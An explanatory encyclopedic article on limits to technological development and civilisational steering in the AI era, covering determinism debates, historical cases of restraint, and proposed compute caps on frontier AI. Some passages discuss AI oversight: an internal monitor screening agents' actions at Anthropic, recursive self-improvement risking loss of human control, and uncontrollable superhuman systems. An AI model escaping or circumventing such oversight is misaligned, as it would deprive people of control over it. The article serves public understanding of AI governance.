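# Limits on technological development and the steering of civilisation in the age of AI

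## What it means to limit a technology and to steer a civilisation

A limit on technological development is a rule that forbids, caps, delays or sets conditions on making a technology, as distinct from a rule about how people may use it. Steering a civilisation means deliberately influencing, over decades or longer, which technologies it builds and in what order, who holds power, and what it comes to value. Both ideas are older than artificial intelligence (AI), though AI is now the case people argue about most. Positions range from permanently banning certain systems, through temporary halts and slower schedules, to having no limits at all.

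A motorway speed limit governs how cars are used, while a law against building engines above a certain power would govern their development and apply even if the engines were never started. Most regulation governs use, which is enough for most technologies because one person's misuse does limited damage that a court can deal with afterwards. There is a case for limiting development when a single misuse could do irreparable damage, or when the technology could spread without anyone choosing to use it. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* includes research, development, deployment and use in the study of AI policy, and treats temporary or permanent pauses on development as one family of proposals among many.

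Limiting a technology also differs from steering a civilisation. Let $P$ be the set of all courses a civilisation could follow, where each course specifies what people build and when. A limit removes some subset $D$ of $P$, while steering tries to bring about particular courses among those that remain. Even a delay removes the courses in which the technology arrives early. People who disagree about the best future can still agree on much of what belongs in $D$, which is a large part of the appeal of limits. But a limit leaves many courses open, some of them dreadful, and does not select among them. Steering also requires a view about which futures are good, and enough confidence to act on it despite the danger of lock-in, a state in which some feature of civilisation becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

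### Kinds of limit

Construction offers an everyday example of each kind. A town that allows no building above six storeys has set a ceiling, a limit at a stated level with no planned end. An inspector who stops work until the wiring passes has ordered a pause, a halt that lasts for a set period or until certain conditions are met. A builder who schedules the floors far enough apart for the concrete below to harden is pacing the work, which continues at a speed that is safe for the structure. A town council that buys longer fire ladders before anyone builds a tower is giving priority to the safer technology. This last policy is called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A government can do this through subsidies alone, without limiting anyone, so it is at least as much a form of steering as of limiting.

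For AI the same ideas fit in a few symbols. Let $c(t)$ stand for the capability of the best systems at time $t$.

- A ceiling requires $c(t) \le L$ for all later times, where $L$ is the stated level.
- A pause requires $dc/dt = 0$ over some interval.
- Pacing requires $dc/dt \le r$, where $r$ is the rate of gain that safety work can match.
- Differential development raises protective capability $s(t)$ relative to $c(t)$, by pushing on either one.

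A pause and a ceiling can look identical when they start, but they differ in what would end them. A pause with a condition that nobody could ever satisfy is in effect a ceiling. The symbols also make the subject look a little more precise than it is, because there is no agreed number for $c$. People who draft limits therefore tend to use something they can count.

### Where the debate began

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-American philosopher, published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He had already presented its core in a lecture, *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), where he argued that all earlier ethics assumed people's actions helped or harmed only their neighbours and contemporaries, and that nature absorbed any other effects. Modern technology made this assumption false, because its effects accumulate, spread across the planet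 and are often irreversible, while our ability to predict them lags behind our ability to cause them. Jonas concluded that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint. He proposed a new rule for public policy rather than private conduct, one version of which reads: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He saw that ordinary politics gives such a rule no backing, because no one lobbies on behalf of the unborn.

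The book added a method that *technology philosophy and faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, describes as a "heuristics of fear". Forecasters make vivid what an innovation might do to later generations, and people train themselves to be moved by the prospect. The book also added a stricter prohibition, that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole, even in the hope of improving human life.

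Jonas acknowledged that logic alone cannot establish the duty, because a person can will the present good at the cost of humanity's future without contradicting themselves. He thought only metaphysics could establish it, and late in the lecture he admitted he was stuck there. In practice, the prohibition also settles only choices between a gamble and a safe course, so it doesn't help when every course, including standing still, puts humanity at some risk.

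Jonas wrote about technology in general, while Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) warned specifically about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, stressed that he was not a Luddite. He worried about self-replication, because one replicating machine or organism can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and guarded information, but the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups.

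He then argued by elimination. Fleeing into space would abandon most people, and the problem might follow those who left. Defensive shields would come too late, and building them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. That left "relinquishment", meaning limiting the development of technologies that were too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He thought this was possible because the United States had already given up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions.

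The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the dangers but objected to the breadth of his remedy. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nanotechnology is where a general trend towards miniaturisation leads, and that countless groups with different goals are pursuing it, so it can't be cancelled like a single project. Its benefits and risks are entangled, he added, so a ban on the field would also block treatments for the sick. He argued that competition makes abstaining ruinous for any one company or country, and that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible practitioners would have the expertise to themselves.

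Kurzweil still wanted some relinquishment, provided it was "fine-grained". His main example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers not build physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. Another example was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions for copying. Devices would instead have to fetch the instructions from a secure central server, whose operators could refuse. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, and estimated that the damage they do is well under a thousandth of the benefit of the networks they infect. This is weak evidence because, as he conceded, computer viruses are not usually lethal. He replied that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator, but that response may come too late if the first outbreak is the catastrophe.

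In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More (2000) called relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercive enforcement would turn into a "frightening dystopia".

By Kurzweil's own account, he and Joy differed over granularity, meaning how broad a range of technology a limit covers. Kurzweil's case for narrow limits is strong in that they give up little, but it is weaker on verification. Joy had observed that verification gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work, and a narrow ban leaves much similar, legitimate work going on beside the forbidden kind. Inspectors may find it easier to confirm that a laboratory is closed than that its staff are avoiding one particular design.

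### AI in 2026, and the words for it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems by running a program that repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers to improve the system's outputs. Much of the debate about how to reach advanced AI concerns whether existing methods will be enough, given sufficient computing power and data.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. Ten thousand chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second at full speed for 100 days (about $8.6 \times 10^{6}$ seconds), perform about $8.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Writing limits in FLOP is attractive because a developer can calculate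 this total before training begins, whereas what the finished system can do becomes known only afterwards.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It is separate from capability, since a system can be very good at achieving the wrong goals. It also does not guarantee good results, since the users may intend harm. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

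Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same. It is full when no human takes part, and Amdahl's law shows why the word "full" matters. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole job goes $1/((1-f)+f/s)$ times faster. With $f = 0.8$, even an infinitely fast AI makes the job at most five times faster, because people still do the last fifth at their old speed. At $f = 1$, that cap disappears. The Decoder, in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*, reported that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The company describes possible futures in which the trend stalls, in which AI does ever more while humans keep setting the direction, or in which self-improvement becomes full. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026),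 expects that full self-improvement could do enormous good in science and healthcare, but that it might also raise the risk of humans losing control.

Part of the remaining gap is what Anthropic calls research taste, the judgment of which problems are worth solving, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. To track the rest, Anthropic borrowed a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises.

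AI progress in 2026 has outpaced some of the tests used to measure it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, meaning that the top systems score too high for the test to tell them apart. In June Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months, and said Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. These are a company's figures about itself, and Claude did much of the measuring. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, a Claude agent catalogued some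 15,000 tasks from a weekly sample of the work. A second Claude agent rated them, and its ratings matched human ones 59% of the time, as 林 (2026) reported in *Anthropic公開AI發展測量工具 揭自動化、算力與代理監管*. That agreement is weaker than it sounds because, with roughly two thirds of the work at AL3 and a quarter at AL4, two raters assigning levels at random in those proportions would agree nearly half the time (assuming the checked tasks had a similar mix, and that a match means exactly the same level). The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% itself, provided the rater's biases stayed constant. Companies cannot yet be compared because the industry lacks a standard method, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes.

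Even on a sceptical reading, these figures blur the line between development and use. When a company uses its best model to help develop the next one, a rule about how staff may use that model is also a limit on development. In August, about 30,000 agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step work with some independence) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that an automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. That rate doesn't measure how often the monitor should have stepped in, which is harder to determine.

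Anthropic also measured compute, which a pacing agreement would most likely ration. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for the part that AI itself carried out. The company calls these estimates conservative and warns that compute is a poor measure of effort, since safety research can take a lot of people's time and few chips. It expects the numbers to shift if companies ever coordinate their pace. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the public argument over slowing down that was under way when the company published the estimates.

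## Can the development of technology be steered at all?

Kurzweil's reply to Joy, that nobody can cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, is a mild form of technological determinism, the view that forces largely beyond deliberate control determine which technologies people develop. If this view is true, a limit on AI could at most change when a system arrives and who builds it. Scholars mostly use "determinist" to criticise others, but the idea is common in AI policy, usually in the form "if we don't build it, someone else will".

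In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Once the precursors of a useful technology exist, somebody soon discovers it.
2. Competition punishes countries and companies that abstain, so they either take the technology up or lose ground to rivals that have.
3. Abstaining therefore changes who develops the technology and when, but not whether anyone does.

One laboratory's restraint may achieve little even if a rule binding every laboratory would achieve a great deal. Similarly, one voter who stays at home almost never changes an election, but it doesn't follow that nothing would change if everyone did. To conclude that restraint is futile, a determinist also has to claim that no rule for all laboratories can hold, because someone will always find it worth breaking, and that claim has to be tested against history.

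### Strong and weak determinism

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work, make the boldest recent claim that people have little control over the course of technology. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone now chooses.

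They apply this to the choice between AI tools that help workers and autonomous agents that replace them. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They argue that the same is true of nearly every job, so companies that build replacements will outcompete companies that build tools, and the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. They also think full automation would be good, chiefly because it would bring medical cures and material abundance. They end by inviting engineers to apply for jobs, so they clearly have an interest in the conclusion, though this does not affect whether the argument is sound.

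The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, made a much more guarded claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. Unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Let $K$ be the set of those capabilities and $D$ the condition that development continues. Then

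$$D \Rightarrow \forall k \in K \;\, \exists t : \text{people have obtained } k \text{ by time } t.$$

The conjecture sets no upper bound on $t$, which may be ten years away or ten thousand. It also concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so flight counts as one capability whether people achieve it with balloons or aeroplanes.

Bostrom's reason for the conjecture is that a neglected capability tends to become easier to develop. Either somebody reaches it by an indirect route, or instruments and general understanding improve until it takes very little effort. He said the conjecture could be false if a capability were physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort, or if people never developed one they could have, even though research elsewhere continued. A permanent ceiling on AI would be an example of the second case. Having a capability doesn't oblige anyone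 to use it, and Bostrom also allowed that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and cultures in place when they do, and chance.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that could keep a whole civilisation on one path, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies compete in war and trade, and those with weaker arrangements either lose to their rivals or copy them to survive. The surviving societies therefore come to resemble each other in whatever helps them compete, even if nobody wanted that result. Dafoe treated this as a special case of a wider theory of selection, in which other pressures can dominate. He also set conditions on where it applies, the most important being scale. Determinists tend to be right about large groups over long periods, while historians who follow one invention closely find people making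 real choices.

Japan's gunmaking dwindled when military competition eased under the Tokugawa shoguns, though historians dispute the size of the decline. The shoguns faced little threat from abroad for more than two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan acquired modern weapons within a few decades.

Competition also favours only technologies that benefit their users while the competition lasts, so a technology that ruined its users would lose. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued that if superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, then it is useless to them and no deep economic force pushes anyone to build it, though people might still do so by mistake. This deters only builders who share that expectation. A company that expects to control its system, or a government that expects the benefits to come well before the harms, still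 has a reason to go ahead.

### What simultaneous invention shows

The main evidence that discoveries follow quickly once their precursors exist is that unconnected people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Barnett and colleagues give the example of Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, who found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other. Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that independent multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once were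 the ones that needed explaining.

If two people invent the same thing independently, the time between their inventions is how much longer the world would have waited had the first inventor never tried. For the jet engine, that gap was about a month.

In a simple model, one team among many dropping out delays a technology far less than a rule that sharply slows every team. Suppose $N$ teams work independently and each succeeds at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The expected wait for the first success is $1/(N\lambda)$, which is one year for 20 teams with $\lambda = 0.05$. If one team drops out, the wait grows to $1/(19 \times 0.05)$, or about 1.05 years, a delay of about 19 days. If a rule instead cuts every team's rate to a tenth, the wait grows to ten years, and it would grow tenfold for any number of teams.

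Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that $N$ is often large and that one team's withdrawal often achieves little. It isn't evidence about common rules, because nobody was trying to stop Hall, Whittle or Bell. The examples also include only technologies that somebody invented, so they leave out any that nobody made even though the precursors existed.

Some technologies have gone undeveloped for long periods. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, but Grace points out that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, gives another example in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and machines of similar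 complexity did not reappear until at least the fourteenth century AD.

Drago also disputes how Barnett and colleagues interpret the Aztecs, who had irrigation, street grids, currency and a tax bureaucracy before any contact with Europe. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never built carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals. Drago answers that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads rather than pull carts. Dafoe's mechanism explains the missing carts better than either side does. No neighbour had carts, so a society without them was at no competitive disadvantage.

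### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if people can limit a technology, they have to choose when to do it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that limiting a technology is difficult both early and late. Early on, a society can still change or drop it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify doing so. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. By the time the effects are clear, factories, jobs, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

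Collingridge's dilemma is about cost and ignorance, and he did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised societies to prefer technologies that they could later correct or abandon at little expense. The dilemma is milder when established theory predicts a technology's harm before anyone builds it, or when a substitute makes late withdrawal cheap.

### Five attempts at restraint

Barnett and colleagues don't claim that every limit fails. They predict failure where a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. Many countries could restrict nuclear power, they say, because coal, oil and gas do the same job for nearly the same price. They accept human cloning as a genuine exception but point out that it would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Against these they set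 several failures. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery and smugglers carried the designs abroad, and the American campaign against strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. (The monarchs were trying to control the use of a machine that already existed, so the press says little about limits on development.)

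Drago objects that this position is unfalsifiable, because whenever people give up a technology, a determinist can say it was never decisive. The objection is fair against anyone who judges a technology's importance only after people have given it up, but it doesn't apply to someone who first asks what people stood to gain and then looks at what they did.

**Recombinant DNA.** In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer spliced foreign genes into bacteria, which copied them. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or joining their DNA to that of animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with graded containment, under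 which riskier experiments needed stronger physical barriers and weaker host bacteria. They kept a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health made such rules a condition of its grants in June 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as no harm appeared. By 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria to make human insulin, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982.

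The pause worked, but it is consistent with determinism, since it delayed the technology by at most two years. It counts against Collingridge's pessimism about acting early, because the biologists knew little about the risks, so they began with strict rules and loosened them as they learned more. They also had an unusually easy group to persuade, because few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public grants and published their results.

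**Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention tested whether military rivals would restrain themselves. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, the unilateral step that gave Joy hope. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it provides for no inspectors, and any member may leave at three months' notice. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, was meanwhile expanding its programme behind a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Estimates of its staff at the peak in the 1980s go as high as about 60,000. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the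 programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

A great power thus broke the rule in secret for well over a decade, which is what determinists would expect. But the United States followed the rule and was not weakened by it. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs are poor battlefield weapons because they act slowly and drift with the wind. Giving up a technology puts a country at a competitive disadvantage only when that technology is better than the ones it keeps.

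**The ozone layer.** Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators from the 1930s and later in spray cans. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in it over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century, and later amendments required them to end it by 1996 and developing countries to end it by 2010, with narrow exemptions. Members restricted trade with non-members, which made staying out expensive, and rich countries paid into a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. Every UN member state has joined. Production of the controlled ozone-depleting gases has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer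 to recover over most of the world around the middle of this century. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one CFC had risen when they should have been falling. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and the emissions soon dropped again.

The protocol removed an existing product, so it shows that people can undo entrenchment, but not that they can refuse a discovery. It also complicates the determinists' exemption for technologies with substitutes, because the limit helped to create the substitute. Chemical companies had let their research on replacements lapse around 1980 and resumed it when regulation loomed. Drago makes a similar point about renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal.

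**Heritable gene editing.** In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the girls could pass the changes on to their children. A third edited child followed. Scientists around the world condemned the work, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime from March 2021. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues reviewed the policies of 106 countries and found 75 that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it. No further births were publicly known by the end of 2025, though several American start-ups had announced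 plans to develop the technique.

Grace counts human genetic modification among the technologies that countries barely pursue, without any explicit agreement, even though it could make them more competitive. The determinists' answer about cloning applies here too. A country that edited embryos today would wait twenty years for the children to grow up, and parents who carry an inherited disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening embryos instead. Several years of restraint are therefore weak evidence that countries would hold back from a technology with immediate benefits. The restraint was also easy to break, since one small team was enough and the authorities began to investigate only when the news became public.

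**Mirror life.** Many molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, might largely fail to recognise such an organism. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread with almost no natural enemies. They thought that making one was probably at least a decade away. Drawing on a 299-page technical report, they recommended that nobody try unless compelling new evidence showed it to be safe, and they asked funders to refuse such work. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. At meetings in 2025, scientists broadly agreed that nobody should make a mirror organism but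 disagreed about which steps towards one should also be ruled out. For example, a mirror version of the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins, could help to make drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also be a step towards a mirror cell.

Collingridge thought that a society this early in a technology's life would know too little to act. With mirror life it knew enough, because established biology lets scientists reason about the danger of an organism that doesn't exist. But nobody has yet had to give up a valuable product or watch a rival ignore the norm, so mirror life isn't yet an example of people resisting temptation.

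### The wider record

Five famous cases are a poor sample, but Grace argues from a much longer list that people commonly slow down valuable technologies out of caution, often too much of it. She cites the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She suspects that people who call technology unstoppable treat any economic pressure as infinitely strong, when both the pressure and the resistance to it are finite.

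Her research group, AI Impacts, has tried to measure that size. The definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases where someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern about harm to others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three such cases that the group has investigated.

- Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The estimated value forgone is \$1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.
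- Some countries have blocked or abandoned nuclear power, at a cost of \$1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year.
- Challenge trials test a vaccine quickly by deliberately infecting volunteers. For COVID-19, doing without them cost an estimated \$1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

Valuable technologies have been held back without a world government. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, much of this restraint came from social norms, especially where regulation backed them up. Regulators lean towards refusing because they get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful. Scientists have particular influence while a technology is young, and they can slow or speed up its development. Research on geoengineering was close to taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the silence,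 and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

Nuclear power suggests a limit to Bostrom's expectation that neglected capabilities get easier. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles, and nuclear plants followed this pattern until about 1970. Then regulation and protest cut the number of new plants, engineers learned less, and the plants stayed expensive. Although general scientific progress makes some capabilities cheaper, others become cheap only if people keep building them.

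AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its dollar figures is that most of the value would have gone to society at large. Finishing a vaccine a month earlier saves lives but may not sell more vaccine, so the temptation for any one actor may have been closer to \$10 billion than \$1 trillion. Its estimates also vary, and in the later discussion it claims only "many thousands" of lives for challenge trials.

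Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. Such cases refute the claim that nobody ever forgoes a tempting technology, but they can't show how often restraint succeeds or how likely it is to succeed next time, because researchers went looking for successes and left out the failed attempts. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and he says that many need much more analysis. Some may turn out to have technical causes, as when early electric cars lost to petrol cars at a time when batteries were poor. Lists like his also tend to miss some successes, because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces for historians to find.

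Barnett and colleagues prefer to judge by nuclear weapons, because they have no substitute. Nine states have them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Many of the states without nuclear weapons could have built their own but rely on an ally's arsenal, which is a kind of substitute. So the limit failed to prevent nuclear weapons but was fairly successful at keeping down the number of states that have them.

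### Where frontier AI falls

Restraint was easiest where people gave up little, few could break the rule, others would notice a breach, and a substitute was available. The ratings in the table are rough judgments.

| Case | Value forgone | Capable actors | Visibility | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Low: a short delay | Few laboratories | High: open publication, public grants | Safer experiments in the meantime |
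| Biological weapons | Low for nuclear powers, higher for others | Dozens of states | Very low | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| CFCs | Moderate, then low | A few large producers at first | High: measurable in the air | Good, within years |
| Heritable gene editing | Low for now, slow to arrive | Many laboratories and clinics | Low before a birth | Embryo screening for most diseases |
| Mirror life | Low so far | None yet | Fairly high while research is open | Mirror molecules made by chemists |
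| Frontier AI | Very high and immediate | Few companies, probably more later | Mixed | Disputed |

Judged by value alone, frontier AI is harder to limit than any of the five. AI Impacts expected AI developers to capture more of the gains from their technology than the makers of nuclear power or geoengineering could, and cited Microsoft's \$10 billion investment in OpenAI. The industry's spending has since far exceeded that sum. A developer also benefits from a model before selling anything, because it can use each model to help build the next, as Anthropic's figures for its own research suggest. Bans on heritable gene editing have never been tested against such quick rewards.

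The number of capable actors is more favourable to steering. Training the most capable systems takes so much compute that only a few companies can do it. In the model of independent teams, the expected wait grows by 25% if one of five teams drops out, but by only about 5% if one of twenty does. This advantage may not last, since better chips and methods let more developers reach any given level of capability.

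Large data centres are hard to hide, but AI Impacts notes that one training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant is soon recognised. It is also unclear whether a taboo could work for AI as it did for geoengineering, because so many researchers have already built careers in AI.

The two companies' founders disagree most about substitutes. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist workers for a while but expect AI that fully replaces them to prevail eventually. Drago expects a large market for tools that keep people employed, and he thinks the scarcity of first-rate researchers gives them real power over what gets built. He warns that this market would shrink if too many people lost their incomes first. A limit on the most dangerous systems resembles the ban on CFCs if narrower or assistive systems can deliver most of the benefits, but nuclear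 weapons are the closer comparison if they can't.

Partly limiting AI may also help less than partly limiting the earlier technologies did. Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so halving the number of plants roughly halves the risk. But AI Impacts observes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a limit that worked as well as the limits on nuclear power would still not be enough.

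### What survives of the determinist argument

Drago accuses Mechanize of inconsistency. If full automation were inevitable, the company would not need to recruit people to bring it about, just as Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history, would not have needed to write a pamphlet calling for one. The objection fails because Barnett and colleagues allow that people can hasten or delay what is coming. But that concession undercuts their claim that the order of technologies is more or less fixed, since order depends on relative timing. If people can bring one technology forward by ten years without moving another, they can choose which comes first whenever the two would have arrived less than ten years apart.

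Abstaining alone from a technology achieves little when many capable rivals keep working on it. This is a much weaker argument against a common rule. The Montreal Protocol held among nearly 200 states, while the Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the one government that most wanted to cheat. Whether a common rule works therefore seems to depend more on the temptation to cheat and the chance of being caught than on any general law of technology.

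Bostrom's conjecture also still stands, because it gives no date and so a record of a few decades can't refute it. It is most difficult for proposals to impose a permanent ceiling. If the cost of building a forbidden system halves every two years, it falls to about a thousandth of its original level in twenty years, and a rule that once had to restrain a handful of companies then has to restrain thousands of groups. A pause avoids this difficulty if it ends early enough, and even if the technology then arrives, the delay can give people time to learn much more about controlling it.

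## Ceilings and prohibitions: where the line could be drawn

A ceiling on AI needs a specified level, but there is no agreed measure of capability, and nobody knows at what level a system would escape human control. People who draft ceilings therefore have to limit something other than capability, and much of their disagreement is about what to limit.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) starts by defining the kind of system he wants to prevent. Many AI companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person. Aguirre finds this too vague because it doesn't specify which person or which tasks. He instead takes AGI to stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). By his definition, full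 AGI matches or exceeds the most capable people on all three.

He thinks the combination matters because it makes people effective, so a system that has it can replace a person altogether. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A very able general system that only answers questions leaves the decisions to the person asking. A personal assistant of modest ability may be both general and autonomous, but people can still correct it. A system without these limitations would be a faster and cheaper substitute for human workers and decision-makers, and companies and governments would hand it more and more of their work. He argues that people would also be unable to control a system well above human level, because nobody can direct something they can neither understand nor predict.

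A missing property can be easy to add. For example, a short program that feeds a passive model's answers back to it as new instructions makes the model more autonomous without further training. In the essay's chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre responds by proposing to put the burden of proof on developers. Whoever builds or runs a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it causes even if nobody proved fault, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Developers could avoid this strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that people can reliably control it. For widely available models, he wants regulators to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

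He wants the line for superintelligence to be less open to dispute. Governments would set hard limits of $10^{27}$ FLOP on the total computation that goes into any AI output and $10^{20}$ FLOP per second on the speed at which a system runs. Developers would have to report anything above $10^{25}$ FLOP or $10^{18}$ FLOP per second. When he wrote, nobody had trained a system with as much as $10^{27}$ FLOP.

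The speed limit exists because a finished system can become more dangerous without extra training if it runs faster or in more copies. Even under this generous limit, a system that needs two trillion operations to produce a word could produce 50 million words a second, about as many as 20 million people talking at once. Aguirre accepts that compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk. He expects his caps to stop a runaway to superintelligence, but not to prevent an AGI that could badly disrupt society, so he also proposes liability and licensing.

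### A much lower cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty's cap on training is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's.

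| Training compute in FLOP | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ | No report | Free |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | No report | Needs approval and monitoring |
| $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ | No report | Banned |
| $10^{25}$ to $10^{27}$ | Report | Banned |
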